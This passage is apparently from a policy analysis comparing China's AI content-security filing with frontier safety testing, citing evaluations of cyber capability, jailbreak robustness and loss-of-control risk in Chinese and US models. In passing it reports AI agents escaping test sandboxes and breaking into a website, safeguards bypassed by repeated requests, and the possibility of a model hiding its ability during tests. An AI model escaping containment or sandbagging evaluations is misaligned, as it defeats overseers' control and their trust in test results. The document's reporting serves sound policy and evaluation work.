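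That ranking is now a year old and depended heavily on likelihood. It predates the escapes from testing environments that American companies disclosed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around a British testing sandbox. CAICT might well rank the risk higher today. But a research centre under the same ministry began a safety benchmark in July 2026 which suggests that the ministry's practical priorities had not moved far. Chen reports that the benchmark responds to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

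CAICT's report also found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This comparison depends less on the report's date. It is an unusually direct admission from a body that helps write Chinese AI standards.

Senior officials probably regard loss of control as a real danger, but they have not yet required much of Chinese companies to prevent it. Some of the official alarm is about foreign models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Such a threat is a good reason to strengthen Chinese networks, but it puts no pressure on Alibaba or DeepSeek to test their own models. When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state newspaper Global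 Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

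## How do Chinese models perform in tests for severe risks?

Published tests give little sign that content-security reviews reliably make models safer against severe risks, though training a model to refuse requests for separatist slogans might also make it refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones in cyberattack capability, but only by several months, and testers have often got dangerous help from them with little effort. Some leading American models also have weak safeguards, so country of origin explains only part of the problem.

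Capability tests measure how much a model could help an attacker if it refused no requests, and safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get that help. A content review mainly affects safeguards. A model that is bad at hacking poses little danger to computer networks whether or not it passed a review, but the next version may be better at hacking.

### Tests across seven risk areas

The broadest Chinese study comes from Shanghai AI Lab, the state-backed institute that co-wrote the framework of green, yellow and red zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were made by DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

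| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
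| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model reached the red zone. The clearest difference in the overall results is between reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and other models, rather than between Chinese and foreign models. The biological and chemical result is the least informative because the lab wanted more detailed analysis of the threats before drawing a firmer conclusion. All 18 models are also old by now.

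The lab used Inspect, a free testing program from UK AISI, for part of its work. Chinese and British testers therefore already share some tools, which would make their results easier to compare.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers eight Chinese and five American models. They retested five of the risk areas, but not collusion or biological and chemical risks. Newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion. A new training method reduced the effect of one model's persuasion on another by up to 62%, so it seems possible to reduce at least some of this risk.

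Concordia AI's monitoring platform does cover biology and chemistry. Concordia AI launched it in late 2025 to track models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The pattern varied a lot between families of models:

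- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early, then fell in the three areas other than loss of control.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

The platform scores both capability and safety, so a higher index can mean that a model is more capable, less safe or both. Capability was already high in biology, where four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

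Later updates are mixed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, then reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Changes in scoring could explain part of the increase, so it is better evidence that risk rose than of how much.

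### Cyberattacks: behind, but not by much

The most detailed figures are for cyberattack capability. Liu and colleagues built a hacking agent around each of ten models and tested it in 32 simulated environments. In 17 of them, the agent had to exploit one known vulnerability on one machine. The others added harmless machines as distractions, networks that the agent had to cross in stages, or firewalls that protect web applications. The agent passed a challenge if it succeeded once in up to five attempts.

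| Model | Country | Score out of 1 | Score if no model beat a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.335 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | China | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | US | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.153 | 0.086 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.075 | 0.075 |
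| Kimi-K2 | China | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | US | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last column is recalculated because Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about the firewalls. They write that no model got past any of the three, but their results show Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax each getting past one. The written statement may well be right, since an earlier run of the same benchmark with seven models, summarised by Concordia AI, also found that none could bypass such defences. If the statement is right, GPT-5.2 was only slightly ahead of Qwen3-max.

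The two best models were American by either measure, but three Chinese models beat Google's, and xAI's came last. No model completed the longest attack.

American government testers found similar results in November 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 50.5% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 42.2%, although it beat Kimi on a second cyber benchmark. Some of the apparent gap between countries may therefore be a gap between closed and open-weight models.

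By July 2026 the models were much stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released K3. It tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Most cyber-capable US models |
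|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | no figure | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 11 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | no figure | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 does lag well behind US models, but its one complete attack is still concerning. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

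The assessment was also preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited the testers to a few evaluations, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

### How long does the lag last?

A capability gap gives defenders time to prepare, so measuring it in months is more useful than comparing scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long network attack, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network attack result because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

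For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That gap is longer than AISI's figures for hacking, but the two do not necessarily conflict because CAISI's estimate covers general capability.

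Lower prices partly make up for Chinese models' weaker performance. AISI estimates that one long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the stronger model, but this only works for tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes complete.

The newest result shows how quickly a reassuring score goes out of date. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model with Anthropic's strongest closed model of June 2026. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither completed AISI's hardest one. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. That was roughly the same as before, but a much more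 dangerous level of capability was now free to download.

### How easily do the safeguards fail?

Some of the most worrying figures on Chinese safeguards come from China itself. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and published the full results in November 2025. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". As Concordia AI reports:

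- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

CAICT has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad. But it tested no foreign models, so these figures cannot show whether Chinese safeguards are worse than foreign ones.

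The British and American tests of 2026 suggest that safeguards were still weak. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. In *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC that the testing firm Mindgard had got two Kimi models to give such instructions, and that Moonshot was reviewing the matter.

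K3's behaviour in the joint test is not directly comparable with that of the American models. To measure the American models' full capability, UK AISI and CAISI had switched off their system-level safeguards, such as filters, which are on in the public versions. The test was a fair comparison of hacking ability, but it did not measure how well American safeguards work.

Other studies do measure safeguards on non-Chinese models, and many of those models also do badly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four American models. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

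Concordia AI found a similar division in late 2025 when it tested 31 ways of getting around models' safeguards. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than four in five questions, and 35% refused fewer than one in five.

Low company-wide ratings also occur outside China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. These grades cover governance and transparency as well as models, so they are weaker evidence about refusals.

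US models have also escaped from test environments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported escapes by their own models shortly before Kimi K3 escaped, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

Much of the apparent Chinese gap may therefore separate Anthropic and OpenAI from almost all other developers, not just Chinese ones.

### Does political training carry over?

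Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers train only one of two copies of a model to pass China's political questions, then ask both for help with weapons and cyberattacks. This would be a good way to test whether the political training changes how a model responds to dangerous requests. Nobody appears to have published even a simpler study that compares how often one model refuses political questions with how often it refuses dangerous requests.

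The American evaluations come closest because they looked at censorship and security in the same models. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship and security shortcomings among its concerns. Just Security, an American law and policy site, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and describes the same combination of serious vulnerabilities and ideological alignment.

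So a model can follow the official line closely and still be insecure. These evaluations cannot show whether it would have been even less secure without its political training.

CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking gives another reason for doubt. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in several languages and measured how often its answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. If Kimi's political caution weakens this much when the language changes, it probably doesn't extend to a different subject such as virology.

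However, the difference between languages could come from the training data and have little to do with what the model learned about refusing. The Chinese text it learned from probably contains more of the official line than the English text does. The measure also counts agreement with talking points, which is not the same as refusal.

Differences between developers are perhaps more informative. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent must all meet the same content rules when they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, yet the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply while that of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen fell. Something other than the content rules must explain this difference. Claude and GPT had the best safeguards in both international comparisons without going through the Chinese assessment. Evidently, good safeguards against severe risks do not require political training, and CAICT's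 results suggest that such training does not guarantee them.

Training in one area can affect behaviour in others. Liu and colleagues found that when 1% to 5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects. A useful habit of refusal might spread the same way. But their result concerns bad behaviour, and reducing the proportion of flawed data improved honesty only slightly.

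The US government may be slow to publish better evidence. In an August 2026 letter, the US congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about CAISI's "recent cessation of publishing information" on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). If CAISI now publishes only the security results of its evaluations, anyone who wants to compare them with its findings on propaganda and censorship has lost a useful source.

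### The filed service and the downloadable model

Even a very poor result abroad does not prove that the Chinese filing process failed, because foreign testers may not have tested the product that Chinese officials accepted.

Open-weight models differ from hosted ones partly in the safeguards around them. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter requests, monitor and ban users, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. AISI explains that these measures depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy once the weights are public. The model's refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Z.AI has started to treat the risks of open weights as a separate problem, and in November 2026 it published a set of precautions with Concordia AI, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,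 2026).

AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro outside the developers' own services, so its results don't reflect any filters on those services. The official DeepSeek chatbot may refuse more requests than AISI's copy did. Similarly, TechInformed notes that Moonshot operates the Kimi assistant but also lets other companies host K3 on their own machines. A Chinese official could fairly object that AISI tested the weights and not the services, but that would do little to reassure a coalition, because an attacker can choose to run the weights instead of using the service.

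The difference should also be smaller than it sounds. The 2025 standard tests unfiltered output, so any training the company did to pass the assessment should remain in the weights, if the company published the same version it filed.

Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all run public chatbots, which they have to file with the CAC. But the CAC's public list is not detailed enough to confirm that a particular version, such as Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 or GLM-4.7, was used in a filed service when it was tested. Some of the tested models may never have been used in one. ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 shares a name with the company's chatbot, but its much smaller Seed-OSS-36B may only have been a download for developers.

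To judge the filing itself, a tester would need to ask a company which version it filed, then put the same questions about weapons and cyberattacks to that version with the filters on and off. Chinese officials could already do this with their test accounts.

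## Would the Chinese assessment pass, condition by condition?

As written, China's mandatory assessment does not fully meet any of the eight conditions that a coalition might set. It does better in practice, because officials test models themselves and can keep a service offline. China's guidance and voluntary measures help with three more conditions. But outsiders know of no Chinese measure in force that both tests for severe risks and lets the state stop a release.

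### The verdicts

In the table, "as written" covers the Interim Measures, the older rules they refer to and the 2025 standard. "As practised" covers what outsiders know about how officials and companies handle the filing. The next column adds TC260's guidance, company promises and the work of state-backed testers.

The verdicts on conditions 4 to 8 do not depend on what the tests are about. If they did, a country that failed the first condition would automatically fail the rest, and the table would not show what the Chinese procedure does well.

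| Condition | As written | As practised | With guidance and voluntary measures | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe risks covered | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | None of the 31 risks names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Officials do not publish their own questions |
| 2. Capability drawn out by capable testers | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | Companies sample prepared questions. A few state-backed laboratories run harder tests on some models |
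| 3. Models and uses in scope | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Only public-facing services have to file, but the guidance also addresses developers |
| 4. Timing | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | The assessment comes before a public launch, but not necessarily before internal use or the release of weights |
| 5. Independence | Not met | Met | Met | A company may assess itself, but officials then test the model too |
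| 6. A stated threshold with a consequence | Partly met | Met | Met | The qualified rate must reach 90%, and officials can withhold acceptance |
| 7. Retesting after changes | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met | Companies must reassess after "important" updates, which the standard does not define |
| 8. Results shared with other members | Not met | Not met | Not met | The CAC publishes the names of accepted services but not their results |

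### What decides the verdicts

**Severe risks and capable testers.** Officials may already ask chatbots about nerve agents, but the available evidence suggests this is not a priority. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* attributes this year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. However, Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. These sources describe official priorities, not the questions used in the assessments, so "unknown" is a fairer rating than "not met".

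The best reason to give China partial credit is a benchmark from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds a "frontier safety" category covering deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous domains, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The same ministry has another benchmark in preparation that apparently keeps to the 31 risks. However, no filing rule requires companies to take the CAICT test, and a benchmark is no substitute for experts who spend weeks trying to bring out a model's full ability.

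Official assurances that Chinese AI is "controllable" should not affect the verdict. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* explains that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's July speech did include his first known public warning about loss of control of AI specifically, but DigiChina found it unclear whether China's leaders share Western researchers' worries about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

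**Scope.** There is no sign that regulators apply the filing to models that a company uses only in-house. Chinese guidance is broader. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, TC260 gives separate advice to model developers and acknowledges that others can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. According to GCSP, the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as in California's SB 53. If so, Chinese guidance already contains something close to the compute threshold that the filing lacks.

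**Timing.** A company can publish the weights or launch abroad before it completes the filing. Voluntary practice varies. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. The condition would require such a delay, but Z.AI chose to do it. Of the 857 Chinese releases in a study reported by China Economic Review, only nine had published safety results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. Companies may have tested some of those privately.

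The verdicts on independence and thresholds improve most when actual practice is taken into account, because officials test the model themselves and can withhold acceptance. The company also knows the 90% pass mark before testing starts. But "met" is a generous verdict for the threshold, since the officials' own criteria are secret and the published mark is an average across all kinds of bad content.

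**Retesting.** China already has a clearer rule for AI companions. That regulation, which Concordia AI confirms is final, requires a security assessment at launch and again after major technical changes. University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* adds that a service must undergo one when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. "Major" is as vague as "important", but a company cannot easily dispute its user count. A coalition would want similar numerical thresholds based on capability.

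**Shared results.** This is the only condition that China fails in every column. Shanghai AI Lab publishes test results, but they cover only some models and don't include the CAC's decisions.

The column that includes guidance makes China's result look somewhat better than it is, because it combines the best parts of several separate measures. Shanghai AI Lab's framework names severe risks, but the lab cannot stop a release. The CAC can stop a public launch, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it considers severe risks when it does so. A coalition would want a single test to meet all eight conditions, and by that standard China would lose most of its partial credit.

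### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with a specialist's knowledge of virology. The model refuses to promote separatism and gives acceptable answers about Chinese history. It also gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus, including advice on why an experiment has failed, to anyone who asks. The company wants to put the model in a public chatbot.

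First, the company assesses its own model. If it writes no questions about pathogens, the model passes and nobody notices the problem. A more careful company might include 20 such questions in a bank of 2,000, and would then expect about ten of them in a sample of 1,000. The model would fail all ten but still have a qualified rate of 99% if its other answers were clean. Engineers who read those ten answers would probably be alarmed, but the reference method does not require them to act if the model has passed.

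The rules on refusal could make the model more dangerous. TC260's 2025 standard lets providers refuse only obviously extreme or illegal requests. A user who claims to be troubleshooting a vaccine experiment has not asked for anything obviously extreme, so a company that followed the rule literally would train its model to help. The standard also treats grossly inaccurate content as a risk in medical information services, so a protocol from such a service could fail for getting the science badly wrong while a correct one passed.

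Next, officials test the model through accounts with the filters on and off, and the filing could stop the chatbot at this stage. If an official asked about the virus, they would see the answer and could send the application back. The company would then probably fine-tune the model until it refused the officials' questions, and apply again. The model would retain its knowledge of virology, and a user might extract it by phrasing the request differently. If no official asked about the virus, the chatbot would receive its filing number.

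Once the service is open, the company has to monitor what users type and have emergency measures ready. Monitoring might catch someone who repeatedly asks in plain words how to make a biological weapon, but by then that person may already have received some useful answers.

The company could also avoid the filing altogether by publishing the weights and never running a chatbot.

A frontier safety test would instead start from the danger. Before testing, the company would write down what result it would consider unacceptable, such as the model giving novices a large advantage in key laboratory steps. Biologists would then question a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and check whether its advice would work. Other specialists would try to get the same help from the version intended for the public. The ten answers that lowered the model's score by one percentage point in the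 content review would be the main finding of this test.

Whether that finding would stop the release depends on the rules around the test. The European code would require the company to withhold the model, while SB 53 would only require a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment. Under a voluntary policy, it would depend on whether the company follows its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such policies from twelve developers, none of them Chinese.

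A frontier test can also miss the problem. The model might recognise the test and hide its ability, or the company might hire weak testers or set its threshold too high. A coalition would have some chance of spotting these faults if it received the full report, but a qualified rate of 99% would give it no reason to look for them.

### The case for counting the assessment

China has already made companies accept that a regulator will examine a product before the public can use it and may keep it offline. Many other governments have not, and they could spend years arguing over whether to create such a power. China would only need to change what its regulator tests, and it could limit the new tests to the few most capable models.

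China has made additions of this kind before. The 2025 standard introduced regular inspections for backdoors, and the regulation on AI companions created an assessment with eight areas of review. CAICT's benchmark could supply some of the material for tests of severe risks. According to Bit Wise, the head of the CAC said in 2024 that China would improve its standards for risk grading, safety testing and emergency response.

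Asia Society's account of Chinese laboratories also supports this case. Asia Society found that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. That attitude is poorly suited to discovering new dangers, but the laboratories would presumably test for severe risks if the rules required it, so changing the standard could have a large effect.

One of the two premises the case needs is that a coalition should give a country credit for having the power to require tests, even if it hasn't yet used that power to require the right tests. This is a judgement about the condition's purpose, and a coalition that mainly wanted China to join might accept it.

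The other premise is that Beijing will add the tests, and the evidence for this is mixed. TC260 removed its warning about weapons and deception, which counts against the premise, but the planned life-cycle safety standards support it. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the plan has been described as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable. Asia Society thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make progress in China, and sees more promise in joint protection against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A pathogen test therefore seems a more realistic first addition than a deception test.

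Adding good tests would also be harder than adding questions to a bank. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature everywhere, including China. Provincial officials used to judging political content could not evaluate a virology protocol without specialist help. Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. This argument helps anyone who wants more chips, but it may be partly true, since thorough tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power.

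### The case against

The strongest argument against counting the assessment is that it tests a model's content rather than its severe risks. The argument depends on performance in a content review being a poor guide to those risks. The pathogen case shows how a model could do well in the review and still be very dangerous, and published tests also suggest this. The argument would be much weaker if an experiment showed that refusal training in one of these areas carries over strongly to the other.

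The assessment may also miss the most dangerous models. This argument assumes that models can do serious harm before or without being offered as a public service in China. The escapes during testing in 2026 support that assumption, and so does the ease with which attackers can download weights. For now, the gap may be smaller than the legal text suggests, since the leading Chinese developers mostly run public chatbots and have to file something. It would widen if a developer began to keep its best models for its own staff.

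Critics can also object that the results are closed to outsiders. This matters if coalition members will not take another country's regulator at its word, and most governments probably would not, especially where China and the United States are concerned. But secrecy is the easiest of these faults to fix, because China could probably share results under a formal agreement. Other countries also keep their results secret.

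The arguments against counting a content-security review as frontier safety testing are clearly stronger, and the first is enough by itself. Even if China extended the present assessment to every model and published every score, a foreign government would still not learn whether any of those models could help someone make a pathogen. The arguments for counting it support only the claim that China could introduce a real testing requirement faster than a country with no such regulator.

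### Would the United States pass?

A Chinese official could reasonably complain that a US-led coalition would be asking China for something Washington does not ask of its own companies. The fairest way to check is to apply the same conditions to the American arrangement of June 2026, using the text the White House published.

| Condition | China's assessment as written | US order as written | Fact that decides the US verdict |
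|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe risks covered | Not met | Partly met | The tests cover cyber capability only |
| 2. Capability drawn out by capable testers | Not met | Unknown | The benchmarking process is classified |
| 3. Models and uses in scope | Not met | Not met | Capability is the trigger, but no company has to take part |
| 4. Timing | Partly met | Partly met | Developers may give access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners |
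| 5. Independence | Not met | Partly met | Federal agencies do the testing, if the developer agrees |
| 6. A stated threshold with a consequence | Partly met | Not met | The threshold decides which models are "covered", not which ones a company may release |
| 7. Retesting after changes | Partly met | Not met | The order has no rule on changed models |
| 8. Results shared with other members | Not met | Not met | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no provision for foreign governments |

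The United States does not meet any condition in full either. It does better than China on what the tests cover and who runs them, but worse on consequences and retesting. The Chinese official's complaint is therefore justified if a coalition accepts the American arrangement as it stands but rejects the Chinese one.

American practice also differs from the text, in much the same direction as Chinese practice. Three weeks after the order, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, given concerns about safety and national security, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The government had no formal power over releases, but it evidently had some influence over this one. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration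 planned to show the framework's details only to selected companies, so a coalition could hardly reject China alone for secrecy.

The United States has a better claim if the coalition counts what companies do voluntarily. Most of the twelve policies that METR compares come from American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had the strongest safeguards in published comparisons. But 17 Chinese companies have also promised to test their models before release. If the coalition credits promises, it should credit both groups on the same terms and then compare their results.

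Binding rules would be more convincing than promises from either country. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Beijing's appeals for cooperation on AI safety would gain credibility if China passed rules at least as strong as SB 53. It predicts that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches seriously while all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. This seems right, but the standard is awkward for Washington because SB 53 is a California law. In July 2026, GCSP could cite only a discussion draft in Congress of a federal law on the most powerful systems.

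The double-standards objection is therefore a good reason to hold the United States to the same eight conditions. It does not help China meet the first one, because a gap in American testing is not evidence of whether a Chinese model could help somebody make a pathogen.

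## How should a coalition classify a country that tests for different risks?

For now, a coalition should accept sound test results for individual Chinese models without recognising China's assessment, and publish what China would have to add to gain wider recognition. Rejecting the test results too would deprive the coalition of information about some of the most capable models that anyone can download. But if the coalition recognised the whole assessment, its members would assume that someone had checked Chinese models for severe risks, and no known Chinese rule requires such checks.

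### Four options

| Option | What the coalition would accept | Effect on China today |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing, until China meets the whole testing condition | China stays outside, and members treat every Chinese model as untested |
| Recognition of the whole regime | A CAC filing number as proof of testing | All 1,245 filed services count as tested |
| Recognition of named parts | Only the Chinese tests that the coalition lists | The list is empty until China adds tests for severe risks |
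| Acceptance of specific results | A sound report on one version of one model, whatever the developer's home country requires | Some Chinese models could qualify, but China itself would not |

Refusal is the simplest option and keeps the condition clear. It also gives Beijing a reason to change its rules, if membership is worth having. But it treats a Chinese developer that pays for excellent outside tests the same as one that does none.

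Recognising the whole regime would appeal to diplomats, because China could join without changing anything, but its tests fail the most important condition.

A coalition that recognised only specific parts of China's assessment would have little to recognise at present. The CAC's power to keep a chatbot offline and its access to unfiltered models are valuable, but neither is a test for severe risks. Partial recognition becomes useful once China adds such a test, because the coalition can then accept the test without addressing the rest of the filing.

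Accepting specific test results requires the least trust in the Chinese state. A report would apply only to the version tested, so a good result for Kimi K3 would not carry over to K3.1 Pro. But as with any voluntary testing, a company can withhold its most dangerous models from testing.

### The cost of getting it wrong

If the coalition admits China and the tests miss a severe risk, companies in member countries might host a Chinese model without further checks, even though no one had tested its answers about pathogens. If membership brought access to advanced chips, the coalition would also be helping to train the next model, which would face the same tests. Other governments that review chatbots for forbidden content could demand the same treatment, and the coalition would find it hard to refuse.

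Excluding China also has drawbacks, because its models are among those that matter most. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's best model of June, is already free to download, and exclusion would not change that. The coalition would probably lose early warnings and any influence over how Chinese laboratories test. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He concludes that American companies must keep their lead, but his warning is also a good reason to get Chinese models tested.

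The coalition can use these harms to set a rough standard of proof. If it thinks wrongly trusting a country is nine times as harmful as wrongly excluding it, it should recognise the country's tests only when it is at least 90% confident in them. If the two errors are equally harmful, 50% is enough. In general, if wrongly trusting is *k* times as harmful, the required confidence is *k*/(*k* + 1).

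Nobody can measure *k* precisely, but the coalition can change it by changing what it offers. Wrongly inviting China to technical meetings would do little harm, while wrongly giving it chips could do a lot. So the coalition can set different standards for different benefits and offer the low-risk ones early.

### What the EU learned from data protection

The European Union has had to judge foreign rules in this way for decades. Its data-protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, but if the European Commission decides that a country's protection is adequate, companies can send data there almost as freely as within the EU. The Commission has to look beyond the country's privacy statute and consider the rule of law, the authorities' access to data and whether there is an independent regulator. It must review each decision at least every four years.

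In its 2015 Schrems judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's to count as "adequate". The country may use different means, but they have to work in practice. The court struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement from 2000 under which American companies certified their own compliance with privacy principles. US national security requirements took precedence over those principles, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge surveillance in court.

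The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. In 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield too, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. By then more than 5,000 companies had signed up. A third arrangement followed in 2023 and survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025.

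China's assessment would clearly fail an "essentially equivalent" test for severe risks. The test allows countries to use different methods, but China's methods address a different danger. The more useful lessons are about how a coalition should make and revise its decisions.

The Commission approved both American arrangements, but the court overruled it. The Commission had strong commercial reasons to keep data moving, and a coalition that badly wanted China as a member would be similarly tempted to approve inadequate tests, probably without a court to correct it. Technical experts who take no part in the negotiations should therefore decide whether a country's tests are good enough.

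Withdrawing recognition is also disruptive once companies depend on it, so it is better to give recognition an expiry date than to wait for a scandal. The EU set its 2021 decisions on the United Kingdom to expire after four years. That would be far too long for AI. A year seems reasonable, given that Moonshot took only about four months to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

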